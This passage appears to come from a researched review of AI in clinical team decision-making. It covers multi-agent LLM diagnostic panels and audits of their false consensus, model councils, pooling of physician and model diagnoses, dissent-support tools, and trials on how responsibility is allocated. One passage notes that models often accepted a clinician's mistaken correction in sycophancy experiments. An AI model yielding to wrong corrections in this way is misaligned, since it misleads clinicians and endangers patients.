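Such a trial could detect influence even if no one knew the right answer. Researchers could choose cases with two defensible plans, such as restarting clozapine under monitoring or trying a long-acting injection first, and have a model write an equally strong argument for each. Each team would read one argument, chosen at random. If 70% of teams chose clozapine after reading the argument for it, and 30% did so after reading the argument for the injection, the model's advice would have shifted the choice by 40 percentage points. Some of that shift could be legitimate persuasion, because each team would have read only one side. Researchers could therefore show other teams only the recommended plan, without reasons. If those teams still followed the recommendation, that would be much stronger evidence of deference.

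## Panels of language models that imitate a medical team

Some developers have built medical teams that consist only of language models. The software gives each copy of a model a role, such as cardiologist or radiologist, lets the copies discuss the patient, and shows the clinician their joint conclusion. Researchers call each member an agent and the team a multi-agent system.

An early example comes from Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*, whose system answers a medical question in four steps:

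1. A moderator agent rates the question's complexity as low, moderate or high.
2. A recruiter agent chooses the team. A simple question goes to one primary care doctor and a moderate one to a group of specialists. The most complex questions pass through a series of teams, which write reports for one another.
3. In moderate cases, the specialists exchange messages over several rounds. If they disagree, the moderator reviews the discussion and gives each of them feedback.
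4. A decision-maker agent reads the discussion or the reports and gives the final answer.

In most of the tests, the agents ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. MDAgents correctly answered 88.7% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, compared with 75.0% when GPT-4 simply answered each question. GPT-4 alone reached 83.9% when the researchers gave it worked examples, had it reason through each question several times and took its most common answer. This method therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain without roles or debate.

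A clinician who reads "five specialists agree" may give the panel more credit than it deserves. Five agents running on one model have the same training and usually the same file, whereas human specialists have different training and often different information, since the radiologist has studied the scan and the nurse has watched the patient. A role is only a few lines of instructions, and in the GPT-5 tumour board simulation mentioned earlier, specialist roles changed the wording of the answers but not the decisions. If the model has learned a wrong rule about a drug, the simulated pharmacist and cardiologist have both learned it. The agents also read each other's answers, so they can copy mistakes from one another in addition to those they already share.

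### What an audit found in 14,400 cases

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how such panels reach agreement. They ran six systems, including MDAgents, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets used text, such as exam questions and research abstracts, and three used pathology or radiology images. Each system answered 100 questions from each set with each of four models, giving 14,400 cases. All the agents in a panel ran on the same model.

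To decide what to count, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label problems in 720 discussion records, and two clinicians merged the labels into ten types of failure. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every case at fixed points without interfering in the discussion.

| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent invents or misreads a finding | 16.6% |
| | An agent ignores or misuses the image or other input | 4.6% |
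| Discussion | The chosen specialties do not fit the question | 22.7% |
| | A specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.7% |
| | Agents repeat their first views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| | Agents leave incompatible claims unresolved | 9.3% |
| Conclusion | The panel follows an agent because of its role | 28.8% |
| | The panel contradicts its own earlier conclusion | 18.5% |
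| | The panel overlooks contradictions in the agents' reasoning | 5.5% |
| | The panel drops a correct minority view | 5.1% |

One pathology case shows how an early error can spread. An agent chose the correct answer but misidentified the specimen's label as a surgical clamp. The others built on this description, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer. In a brain scan case, an agent in the minority correctly described the fluid-filled spaces as enlarged, but the summary kept the view of the two agents who described them as normal.

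The 5.1% figure for lost minority views is a share of all audited cases, including those with no correct minority, so it doesn't show how often a lone agent with the right answer prevails. In the second and third rounds, panels dropped a correct minority view in 17% to 19% of the steps where they summarised or decided, compared with about 4% in the first round. Several of the systems stop once their agents agree, so their later rounds contain mostly disputed cases, where a correct minority is more likely to exist. The increase therefore doesn't prove that longer discussion makes panels worse.

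The 98.4% figure counts any case with at least one repetition, and some of that repetition may be harmless, since an agent that was right the first time may have nothing to add to a multiple-choice question. Even so, the figure means that agreement after three rounds rarely comes from three separate checks.

Following an agent because of its role is deference as defined earlier. In one case, two specialists kept the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the summarising agent followed the agent labelled "Radiology" and changed the panel's answer. A human team would have some reason to trust its radiologist on a scan, but here the label added no expertise because the same model played every role.

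The audit probably overstates how often the most common failures occur. Clinicians reviewed 200 failures that Gemini had reported and rejected 48, but found only six failures in 200 steps that it had passed. A case counts as a failure if Gemini flags any of its steps, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the discussion. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models under test, so it sometimes judged its own output.

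A flawed discussion can still produce a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues compared each panel with a single model answering the same questions. Some panels were more accurate, but many did worse when the single model was strong.

### How the chair's personality changes the decision

Many of these systems leave the final decision to one agent. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, tested whether that agent's personality matters. Their simulated department of seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The agents' reports on each patient's condition and risks were identical in every run, and the researchers changed only the instructions for the chair and the chair's deputy.

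A neutral chair could run the meeting in any style. A consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions, an autocratic chair had to decide quickly and dismiss objections, and an avoidant chair had to dwell on risks and look for more evidence. Each chair decided every case three times.

| Chair | Operate now | Surgery planned, now or later | Cases with the same decision in all three runs | Same decision expected by chance |
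|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

The instructions mostly changed when the department would operate. The avoidant chair nearly always ordered further tests first.

Bai and colleagues describe this as trading noise for bias. Noise is the variation between decisions that should be the same, and bias is a consistent shift in one direction, measured here against the neutral chair. The autocratic and avoidant chairs gave the same answer more often when they decided a case again, but mainly because they gave nearly every patient the same answer. If a chair chooses each option i in a share pᵢ of its runs, regardless of the patient, the chance that three runs agree is

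p₁³ + p₂³ + …

For the autocratic chair, the agreement expected by chance across three runs is 0.933³ + 0.067³, or 81%. Its actual agreement was 4 percentage points higher, while the neutral chair's was 25 points above chance. A hospital that judged reliability by running each case three times would prefer the autocratic and avoidant chairs, although one almost always operated at once and the other almost never did.

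One patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking, balance and memory were getting worse. His scans suggested excess fluid in the brain and pressure on the spinal cord. The neutral chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse and they later had to drain the fluid.

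The study can't show which chair made the best decisions, because the published treatment was only one team's choice. Because a chair told to decide quickly can be expected to do so, the researchers repeated the experiment with instructions that described only personality, such as an autocratic chair whose self-esteem depends on being right. Autocratic chairs then chose to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs and avoidant chairs in 15%, so much of the effect remained. However, the deputy's instructions had also changed, and results from simulated chairs are not evidence about human ones.

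The autocratic chair following explicit rules left 72% of the neurologist's warning signs unaddressed, compared with 50% for the neutral chair. But it acted on 76% of the signs that could change the decision, which the software had listed for it to answer. The list may have helped, or the chair may have responded to these signs because they were more important.

### When a panel does better

The best evidence for panels comes from Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*. They assembled three councils of four different models and gave each council 100 written eye cases. Each model first produced a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps without seeing the others' answers. All four models next reviewed and ranked the anonymised answers. A chair model then read the answers and reviews and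 wrote the council's response.

| Type of model | Correct diagnosis: members' average | Correct diagnosis: council | Potentially harmful answers: members' average | Potentially harmful answers: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Faster, cheaper commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

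Accuracy improved more in the weaker groups, and most in the cheaper commercial models. The rate of harm fell most in percentage points among the open models, but it fell most proportionally among the leading models, whose council more than halved it.

These comparisons are with the average council member. GPT-5.2, a member of the cheaper council, gave harmful answers in 9% of cases, compared with 16% for its council. A hospital that knew which model was best could have done better by using it alone. The council also needed nine model responses per case (four answers, four reviews and a synthesis), while a single model needed one.

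Misaghi and colleagues found that councils gave far fewer harmful answers than individual models, but reduced harm from omissions alone by less than other kinds of harm. Omissions alone accounted for 60% of the councils' harmful answers and 45% of the individual models'. As a share of all answers, this was about 10% for the councils and 14% for the individual models. The researchers suggest that councils may leave out relevant findings when the members don't all mention them.

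Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, and a second model, o4-mini, repeated the grading. No clinicians graded them. The two models' grades matched closely on diagnoses but only moderately on harm. Both models gave the councils better grades.

The ophthalmology study and the audit are compatible, because the study measured the councils' answers and the audit measured how panels reached theirs. The councils combined models from different companies, gave them no specialist roles, and allowed one round of anonymous review. Each audited panel used a single model, and several kept discussing until the agents agreed. Most of the audited systems started with separate answers, as the councils did, so this is not the main difference between the designs.

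The variety of models may matter most. Misaghi and colleagues cite an experiment in which panels with models from several companies diagnosed rare and complex diseases better than panels from a single company. One of the audited systems, ReConcile, was designed to combine different models, so running it on a single model may have removed its main advantage. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, two of the three mixed-model systems did worse than GPT-4 alone on the licensing-style questions.

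The ophthalmology trial also didn't include a council whose chair read the four answers without the reviews, so it can't separate the benefit of deliberation from the benefit of combining four independent opinions.

### Letting a clinician inspect and steer the debate

Clinicians could guard against false consensus by reading the discussion, but this can be difficult. For *Within the MDT Room*, Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians try an existing multi-agent system on rare-disease cases and then interviewed them. All eight struggled to follow which agent had used which evidence, and seven found disagreements hard to spot. One pointed out that dissent interrupts the conversation in a real meeting, but here it was buried in neighbouring paragraphs. When an agent misread a test, another clinician said, "I cannot correct it fast enough", because the agent had already based further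 suggestions on the mistake.

The researchers then designed MDTRoom, which divides the debate into three panels. The first shows the patient's data, with badges marking which agents used each item and for which diagnosis. The second shows each agent's opinion round by round and highlights changes. The third lists conflicts as active or resolved. If the cardiology agent misreads a blood test, the clinician can select the result, write a correction and send it to that agent alone. The agent reconsiders, and its new answer appears as another round, while the earlier rounds stay visible.

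Twelve people with clinical backgrounds, ten of them under 30, diagnosed one case with MDTRoom and another with a plain transcript of the agents' discussion. They rated both on seven-point scales:

| Rating | MDTRoom | Plain transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Could follow how agents' opinions changed | 6.17 | 3.75 |
| Could see why agents disagreed | 5.58 | 3.25 |
| Could correct one agent without restarting | 5.83 | 3.67 |
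| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.83 | 5.42 |
| Understood the overall reasoning | 5.33 | 4.75 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.67 | 5.42 |
| Own performance | 4.67 | 4.67 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last three were not. All 12 participants preferred MDTRoom. Six also said that the conflict markers drew their attention to unusual findings.

Participants liked the interface and felt better able to inspect the debate, but Kuai and colleagues report only ratings and interviews, with no scores for the diagnoses, so the results don't show whether anyone caught more errors. The agents also generated each participant's debate live, so some participants may have had more errors to find than others. A better test would use recorded debates, some with a known error, and count how many errors and false alarms clinicians reported with each interface.

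MDTRoom could hide errors because it marks a conflict as resolved when the agents stop disagreeing and encourages clinicians to concentrate on active conflicts. If the agents have dropped a correct minority view, that conflict will be listed as resolved. An agent may also accept a clinician's mistaken correction, as models often did in the sycophancy experiments, though the record of earlier rounds would let a careful reader see when the agent changed its answer.

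### Scoring a second opinion before and after discussion

A useful second opinion must do more than name the right disease. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to 300 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on eight separate qualities: factual accuracy, choice of priorities, use of the patient's data, coherence, alternative diagnoses, the final conclusion, treatment planning and safety. Physicians rated answers to 110 of the cases, and the researchers used these ratings to calibrate a model that then scored answers to the other 190.

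The benchmark scores both the opinion each specialist agent writes independently and the final report the panel writes after discussing those opinions. Eight models each completed the task in free prose and in a structured format, producing 3,040 final reports. The benchmark gives no credit for agreement itself, because Bokov and colleagues argue that consensus can't substitute for quality.

In the structured format, the final reports scored higher on average than the main specialist's first opinion on all five qualities that applied to both. The biggest gains were in priorities, factual accuracy and coherence. The choice of model made more difference than the format, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest scores. It also reached consensus in the fewest rounds, which could mean its first opinions were better or its agents conceded more easily.

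Discussion may not fully explain the higher scores. Each panel ran on a single model, and a model can also improve its answer by revising it several times on its own. Bokov and colleagues cite research outside medicine suggesting that debate has a much smaller advantage over a single model when both use the same amount of computing.

A panel's average score can also rise even when discussion makes its answers to some cases worse. Similarly, some physicians in the Tool to Teammate trial scored lower after reading the model's analysis. Researchers can count both the gains and the losses by comparing scores from before and after the discussion.

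## Pooling separate opinions and supporting dissent

It is unclear whether the councils of models that diagnosed eye diseases gained from reviewing one another's answers or simply from having four answers to combine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested combining answers from physicians and models without any discussion. They took diagnoses that physicians had already made on their own, gave the same cases to language models, and merged the answers with a formula. Physicians and models never saw each other's opinions, so neither could defer to the other.

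The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors write up cases for colleagues to solve. Physicians reveal the patient's symptoms, records and test results piece by piece, submit one diagnosis or a ranked list, and only then see the accepted answer. The researchers used 2,133 cases and 40,762 answers from physicians, more than half of whom were still in training. They gave the same cases to five models that are now several generations old (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B), and each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood.

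### Turning many lists into one

To count votes for each diagnosis, software must treat synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same disease. Zöller and colleagues therefore translated every diagnosis into a code from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives synonyms the same code. Their program tidied up spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked for an entry with the same wording. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a language-processing model chose the entry with the closest meaning.

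When tested on diagnoses that already had an exact match, this model chose the same code 99.4% of the time. Those diagnoses were easier to code, however, and the model had to assign a code to every phrase, so it may have made more mistakes on the unusual wordings it was meant to handle.

Each diagnosis then receives points from every member who listed it:

score = sum of (member's weight ÷ rank on that member's list).

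The researchers set the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one, because many of them had solved only a few cases. Every weight starts at 1. When a member gets a case right, their weight rises by the share of the group that got it wrong, so members gain more for solving cases that others miss. In a group of three, a member who is the only one right gains two thirds of a point, two members who are right gain a third each, and nobody gains if all three are right.

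Here is an invented example with two physicians and a model, for a patient with chest pain and breathlessness:

| Diagnosis | Physician A (weight 1) | Physician B (weight 1) | Model (weight 1.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Pneumonia | – | 1st: 1 | 3rd: 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Inflammation around the heart | – | – | 1st: 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Heart attack | 1st: 1 | – | – | 1 |

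The clot comes top although nobody ranked it first. The three members disagree about the likeliest disease, but they all thought of the clot.

A lone physician has less power in a pair with a more heavily weighted model. Suppose the physician names a single diagnosis, which the model has missed. It scores 1 and the model's first choice scores 1.4, so the physician's diagnosis comes second, ahead of the model's second choice at 0.7. It therefore helps the patient only if somebody looks beyond the top diagnosis on the list.

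Weighting members' opinions by accuracy usually improved the results, but a hospital would rarely know how accurate each of its clinicians is. Even when every member counted equally, mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and individual models.

### Why the mixed groups did better

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models combined did better than 85% of physicians. This comparison may overstate the models' accuracy, because they always gave five diagnoses and a physician could stop at one. Every model was more accurate when combined with a single physician than on its own. Adding a model also improved the accuracy of groups of one to five physicians, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Groups that combined models with medical students could outperform groups of physicians.

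Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different mistakes. The models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. Physicians missed it in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

By a rough estimate from these ranges, the model with the fewest misses and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases (34% × 70%), compared with the 17% (34% × 49%) expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation of their errors, ρ in the earlier calculation, was therefore about 0.3. Some overlap is unavoidable because some cases are confusing for both physicians and models.

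The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially on wrong answers. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they tended to name different diseases, so no single wrong diagnosis collected as many points as it would have if they had agreed. Zöller and colleagues did not vary the overlap in errors while holding accuracy constant, so they haven't strictly proved that low overlap caused the gain. But the weakest model generally helped a little despite being less accurate than the average physician, and it could do so only by being right where physicians were wrong. Asking one model the same question 20 times and keeping the majority answer, as in the experiment on harmful next steps, provides much less variety in errors.

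Physicians would probably add less to a current model, since the best of the five models already gained the least from them. If a newer model missed the diagnosis in 10% of such cases and a physician named it in 30% of the cases the model missed, their combined lists would miss it in 7%, a gain of 3 percentage points. For the best model in the study, the same calculation gives 10 points. The cases a strong model misses may also be the ones physicians find hardest. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

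A team can pool opinions without asking five doctors about every patient. Zöller and colleagues suggest a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which another physician gives an opinion only if the first one disagrees with the models or is unsure. In the earlier example of a physician and a model with independent errors, the two agree in 68% of cases, and there a third vote couldn't change the majority. If a second, equally accurate physician settles the other 32%, the group is right in 89.6% of cases, the same as if all three had voted every time. This method doesn't catch the 4% of cases in which the physician and the model are both wrong, because they agree and no second physician is consulted. If the model is shown the physician's answer and copies it, there will be more such cases.

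### Giving the pooled list to the model

Lam and colleagues tested a different use of pooled opinions in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and five models diagnosed 35 complex cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The residents worked alone, then saw the list of diagnoses from the best model, OpenAI's o1, and revised their answers. Their accuracy rose, though part of the gain may have come from looking at the cases a second time.

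The researchers also gave the residents' lists of diagnoses to the models. A single resident's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse. With the combined lists of several residents, the models consistently named the correct diagnosis and ranked it first more often.

This gain comes from sharing opinions, whereas Zöller and colleagues' groups gained from keeping them separate. A model given a list tends to copy from it, as Lopez and colleagues showed with expert and misleading reasoning, so the result depends on whether the list contains the right answer. A pooled list is much more likely to contain it. In the Human Diagnosis Project data, individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, compared with 22% for groups of five. That would explain why the combined list helped more reliably than one resident's list.

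A model that has read the residents' list can edit it well, but its answer is no longer a separate vote. If the team pooled that answer with the list, each diagnosis the model had copied would be counted twice. In the third design suggested for the Tool to Teammate trial, the residents and the model each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. The team can then count the model's stored answer as its vote and still ask for a revised list afterwards.

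Headline figures often don't show which kind of combination produced a gain. Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that, in work from the Sant Joan de Déu children's hospital, accuracy peaked at 94.3% when AI tools had extended clinical information and worked alongside human experts. The extra information and the experts could each have raised the figure, so it doesn't measure what pooling adds.

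### What a formula leaves out

Pooling votes combines people's conclusions without sharing the facts behind them. Suppose the night nurse saw the patient hiding tablets and votes for "relapse because of missed medication", while five colleagues vote for "drug not working". They outvote her, but in a discussion she could tell them what she saw and might change their minds. Pooling by itself can't solve a hidden profile, since the members never learn what the others know.

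The physicians on the platform also couldn't ask the patient questions. They and the models all worked from one author's written account, so if the author had misunderstood the patient, they would all have started from the same mistake. This matters most in psychiatry, which depends heavily on what patients say about themselves. A psychiatric formulation also can't be matched to a single code.

Nobody is responsible for the pooled list either. In the invented example, the group's first choice is a clot that nobody argued for. Somebody still has to decide whether to start a blood thinner, explain it to the patient and notice if the treatment isn't working, but the list includes no reasoning for that person to check. Zöller and colleagues only simulated groups by combining stored answers and showed the pooled diagnoses to no one, so whether physicians would follow such a list wisely remains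 untested.

For these reasons, a clinical team will usually still need to talk after members record their views, and a junior member who disagrees will still have to say so in front of senior colleagues.

### Two ways for a model to support a lone dissenter

Unlike the studies of pooling, the experiments on supporting dissent with language models used lay people. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, recruited 96 Korean adults, with an average age of 27, for text-chat discussions in 24 groups of four. Three members played seniors in a company and one played a junior. The seniors' instructions favoured safe choices and the junior's favoured bold ones, so the junior nearly always started in a minority of one. The junior also believed that their own bonus would be decided by the seniors.

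Each group had 20 minutes to choose an employee for promotion and another 20 to choose a contractor. It did one of these tasks without AI and the other with GPT-4o in one of two roles:

- As a devil's advocate, the model joined in after every eight messages and questioned the majority's view, usually by asking about something the group had overlooked.
- As a mediator, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections. The model reworded these and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that a colleague stood behind the message.

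Twelve groups tried each role. The juniors then rated their experience from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' average | No AI | Devil's advocate | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling safe to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (lower is better) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

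The private channel was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it than with no AI at all. Interviews suggest why. Seniors paid little attention to the model, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did not harm the junior when the model was only playing devil's advocate, but when it passed on the junior's own objection, the junior watched three seniors ignore it and could not claim it without giving up anonymity. Juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on.

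The evidence for Lee and colleagues' claim that mediation increased participation is weak. Juniors sent about the same number of messages in every condition, and the increase in how much they typed was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for a fall in psychological safety was statistically much stronger, but the size of the fall is uncertain because only 12 juniors used the mediator.

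Neither role gave the juniors much power. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not measure whether dissent made decisions more accurate or helped groups rely on AI more appropriately.

That gap matters because a devil's advocate objects whether or not the majority is wrong. Suppose a team's first decision is right in 80 cases out of 100. If the model's objections overturn 30% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, the team corrects six mistakes and makes eight new ones. For this team, the objections help only if they are more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Alsobay's experiment with facilitators also gives a reason not to judge such tools by how much people say.

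For a ward, the devil's advocate looks like the safer of the two designs. A night nurse's report is credible because she was there, and it would lose that credibility if it appeared as a model's remark. If the model instead posted the question "Has anyone seen him take the tablets?", she could answer under her own name. Lee and colleagues propose that groups should also have to reply briefly to each counterargument before they vote, which would make the counterarguments harder to ignore. They haven't tested this, and a psychiatrist and nurse have a working relationship that strangers in a chat window lack.

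### Human and AI advisers who are equally accurate

Some seniors ignored a message because it came from an AI, which raises the wider question of whether an AI's opinion creates less pressure to conform than a colleague's. Deutsch and Gerard expected a machine to influence people only through the information it supplied. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*.

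In the first experiment, 60 American lay people imagined that they were assistant physicians deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel. In each of 52 scenarios, they learned one symptom, which pointed to the right disease two times out of three. They also saw one to three earlier diagnoses, each labelled as coming from a human or an AI clinician, although no real clinician or AI was involved. They were told that every clinician was also right two times out of three and had examined separate information.

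A piece of evidence that is right two times out of three should double the odds of the disease it points to. If the odds of appendicitis start out even, and the symptom and one clinician both point to it, the odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Zhong and colleagues used participants' choices and stated confidence to estimate how much weight they gave each source. A source with a weight of β multiplied the odds by 2 to the power of β, so a weight of 1 means that it doubled them, as it should.

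| Source | Weight, equal accuracy (experiment 1) | Weight, varying accuracy (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's symptom | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Human clinician | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| AI clinician | 0.87 | 0.30 |

Participants trusted the symptom they had been given more than anyone's advice. In the first experiment, they also gave human advice significantly more weight than AI advice, but the practical difference was small. If a participant started at 50% confidence, a human's diagnosis would raise it to 67% and an AI's to about 65%.

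Zhong and colleagues call this extra weight given to humans normative influence, because both sources were equally accurate. The term is doubtful, since there was nobody whose approval a participant could win or lose. Some participants may not have believed that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The psychiatrists in Maslej and colleagues' experiment also rated correct advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

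The second experiment, with 50 participants, varied the clinicians' accuracy and showed it in a bar chart for every scenario. Three human clinicians now faced one AI clinician, or three AI clinicians faced one human. Participants no longer preferred humans. They followed the majority about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the lone clinician and a little over 30% of the time when it was less accurate, whether the majority was human or AI.

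Zhong and colleagues suggest that the bar charts may have drawn attention to accuracy and away from who was advising. Another possible explanation is that keeping track of different accuracies took so much effort that participants gave less weight to everything. Participants in the first experiment had read the accuracy figure only once, so they may have relied on the label instead. The experiments tested none of these explanations.

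The second experiment may also have been too insensitive to detect the preference for human advice. Participants chose the likelier disease 68% of the time both when the evidence barely favoured it and when the evidence made it 99% certain, so many were probably struggling with the task. They gave all advice so little weight that the same proportional preference would have produced a difference of only about 0.04 between the weights for human and AI advice. The failure to replicate is therefore weak evidence that showing accuracy figures removes a bias against AI. Neither experiment included a senior clinician, whose rank may matter more than whether the adviser is a human or a machine.

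The assumption that all the clinicians had separate information is also unlikely to hold for AI advisers in a hospital. In one scenario, three AI clinicians with 65% accuracy diagnose diverticulitis, while the symptom and a human clinician, each with 55% accuracy, point to appendicitis. If the three AIs judged independently, the chance of diverticulitis is 81%. If they are copies of one model that read the same file and always answer alike, they count as one opinion, and the chance falls to 55%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that people may think of several AI advisers as one entity, which would be nearly correct for a panel running on a single model.

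## Responsibility and reputation: what clinicians risk by following or overruling AI

What clinicians do with a model's advice may depend partly on who will be blamed if patients come to harm. Clinicians face lawsuits in such cases, and their colleagues notice how they reach decisions. People in online experiments, by contrast, lose nothing by ignoring an adviser, whether human or AI.

Clinicians don't agree on who should take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system. In a European Society of Radiology survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% preferred that the radiologist and the manufacturer share it.

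### Four ways of dividing responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling physicians how responsibility is divided changes how they diagnose. They randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital physicians in China to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten short cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing exam.

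For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. They then saw a diagnosis and supporting reasons from GPT-5.2 and recorded whether they agreed. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. Otherwise, the software asked whether they wanted to revise their answer.

The protocol for *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes what each group saw:

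- The control group received no statement about responsibility.
- The full-responsibility group read that the physician alone was responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI was involved.
- The equal-responsibility group read that the physician and the AI shared responsibility equally.
- The dynamic-responsibility group saw how confident the AI was. When their diagnosis differed from the AI's, a prompt also told them to check the information and take responsibility for the final decision.

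| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Physicians in the dynamic group scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group on diagnostic accuracy (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group scored 9.6 points lower than the control group, which could be due to chance, but its confidence matched its accuracy significantly less well. Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no clear difference, perhaps because most doctors would assume this anyway.

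The last column shows what Liu and Wu call calibration, the absolute difference between a physician's confidence and whether the diagnosis was correct. The gaps look too small to be averages over single cases. Physicians in the dynamic group were wrong 28% of the time, so an average gap of 4 points would mean that they were almost certain of their right answers and had almost no confidence in their wrong ones. Liu and Wu probably compared each physician's average confidence with their share of correct answers instead. By that measure, a physician who is 70% confident about every case and right in seven out of ten is perfectly calibrated, even though their confidence is no higher for the right diagnoses than for the wrong ones.

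### More reliance or better reliance?

The trial measured reliance by agreement, meaning that the physician endorsed the main elements of the AI's reasoning, and adjustment, meaning that they changed their diagnosis after seeing its advice. Both were higher in the equal and dynamic groups than in the other two, and neither differed significantly between these two groups. Yet their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points. A hospital that tracked only how often its doctors accepted the AI's advice would have seen little difference between the most and least accurate arrangements.

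Neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones, so the trial shows only indirectly whether physicians relied on the advice more appropriately or just more. The groups' first diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy, so most of the later gap must come from what physicians did after seeing the advice. The dynamic group probably made better changes than the equal group. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so there is no direct evidence of appropriate reliance. If it was right in nine cases out of ten, even the dynamic group ignored a lot of good advice.

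It is also doubtful that responsibility explains the dynamic group's success. According to the protocol, this group also saw the AI's confidence level, although Liu and Wu write that the groups differed only in how responsibility was allocated. Seeing the confidence level could have helped physicians choose which advice to follow, much as the coloured light may have done in the second Lahore trial. A fifth group that saw the confidence level without the prompt would test this. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the session as about ten minutes long, including a questionnaire. That left less than a minute per case, so physicians had little time for the careful checking they were prompted to do.

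Some details of the trial's conduct are unclear too. Liu and Wu say they registered their plan before collecting data, but the protocol says only that they registered it before formal analysis. The registry dates the first enrolment to 1 December 2025, nearly four weeks before the ethics committee approved the trial, so one of those dates may be wrong.

No physician in any group risked a complaint or a lawsuit. Physicians on a ward would also find it hard to believe the statement that an AI shares half of the responsibility, since a patient can't sue a language model.

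### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules an AI

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues studied the legal risk by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Participants read about two radiologists who had each missed an abnormality, one in a stroke patient's brain and one in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also examined the images, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the missed brain bleed:

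| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist overruled it | Nearly 75% |

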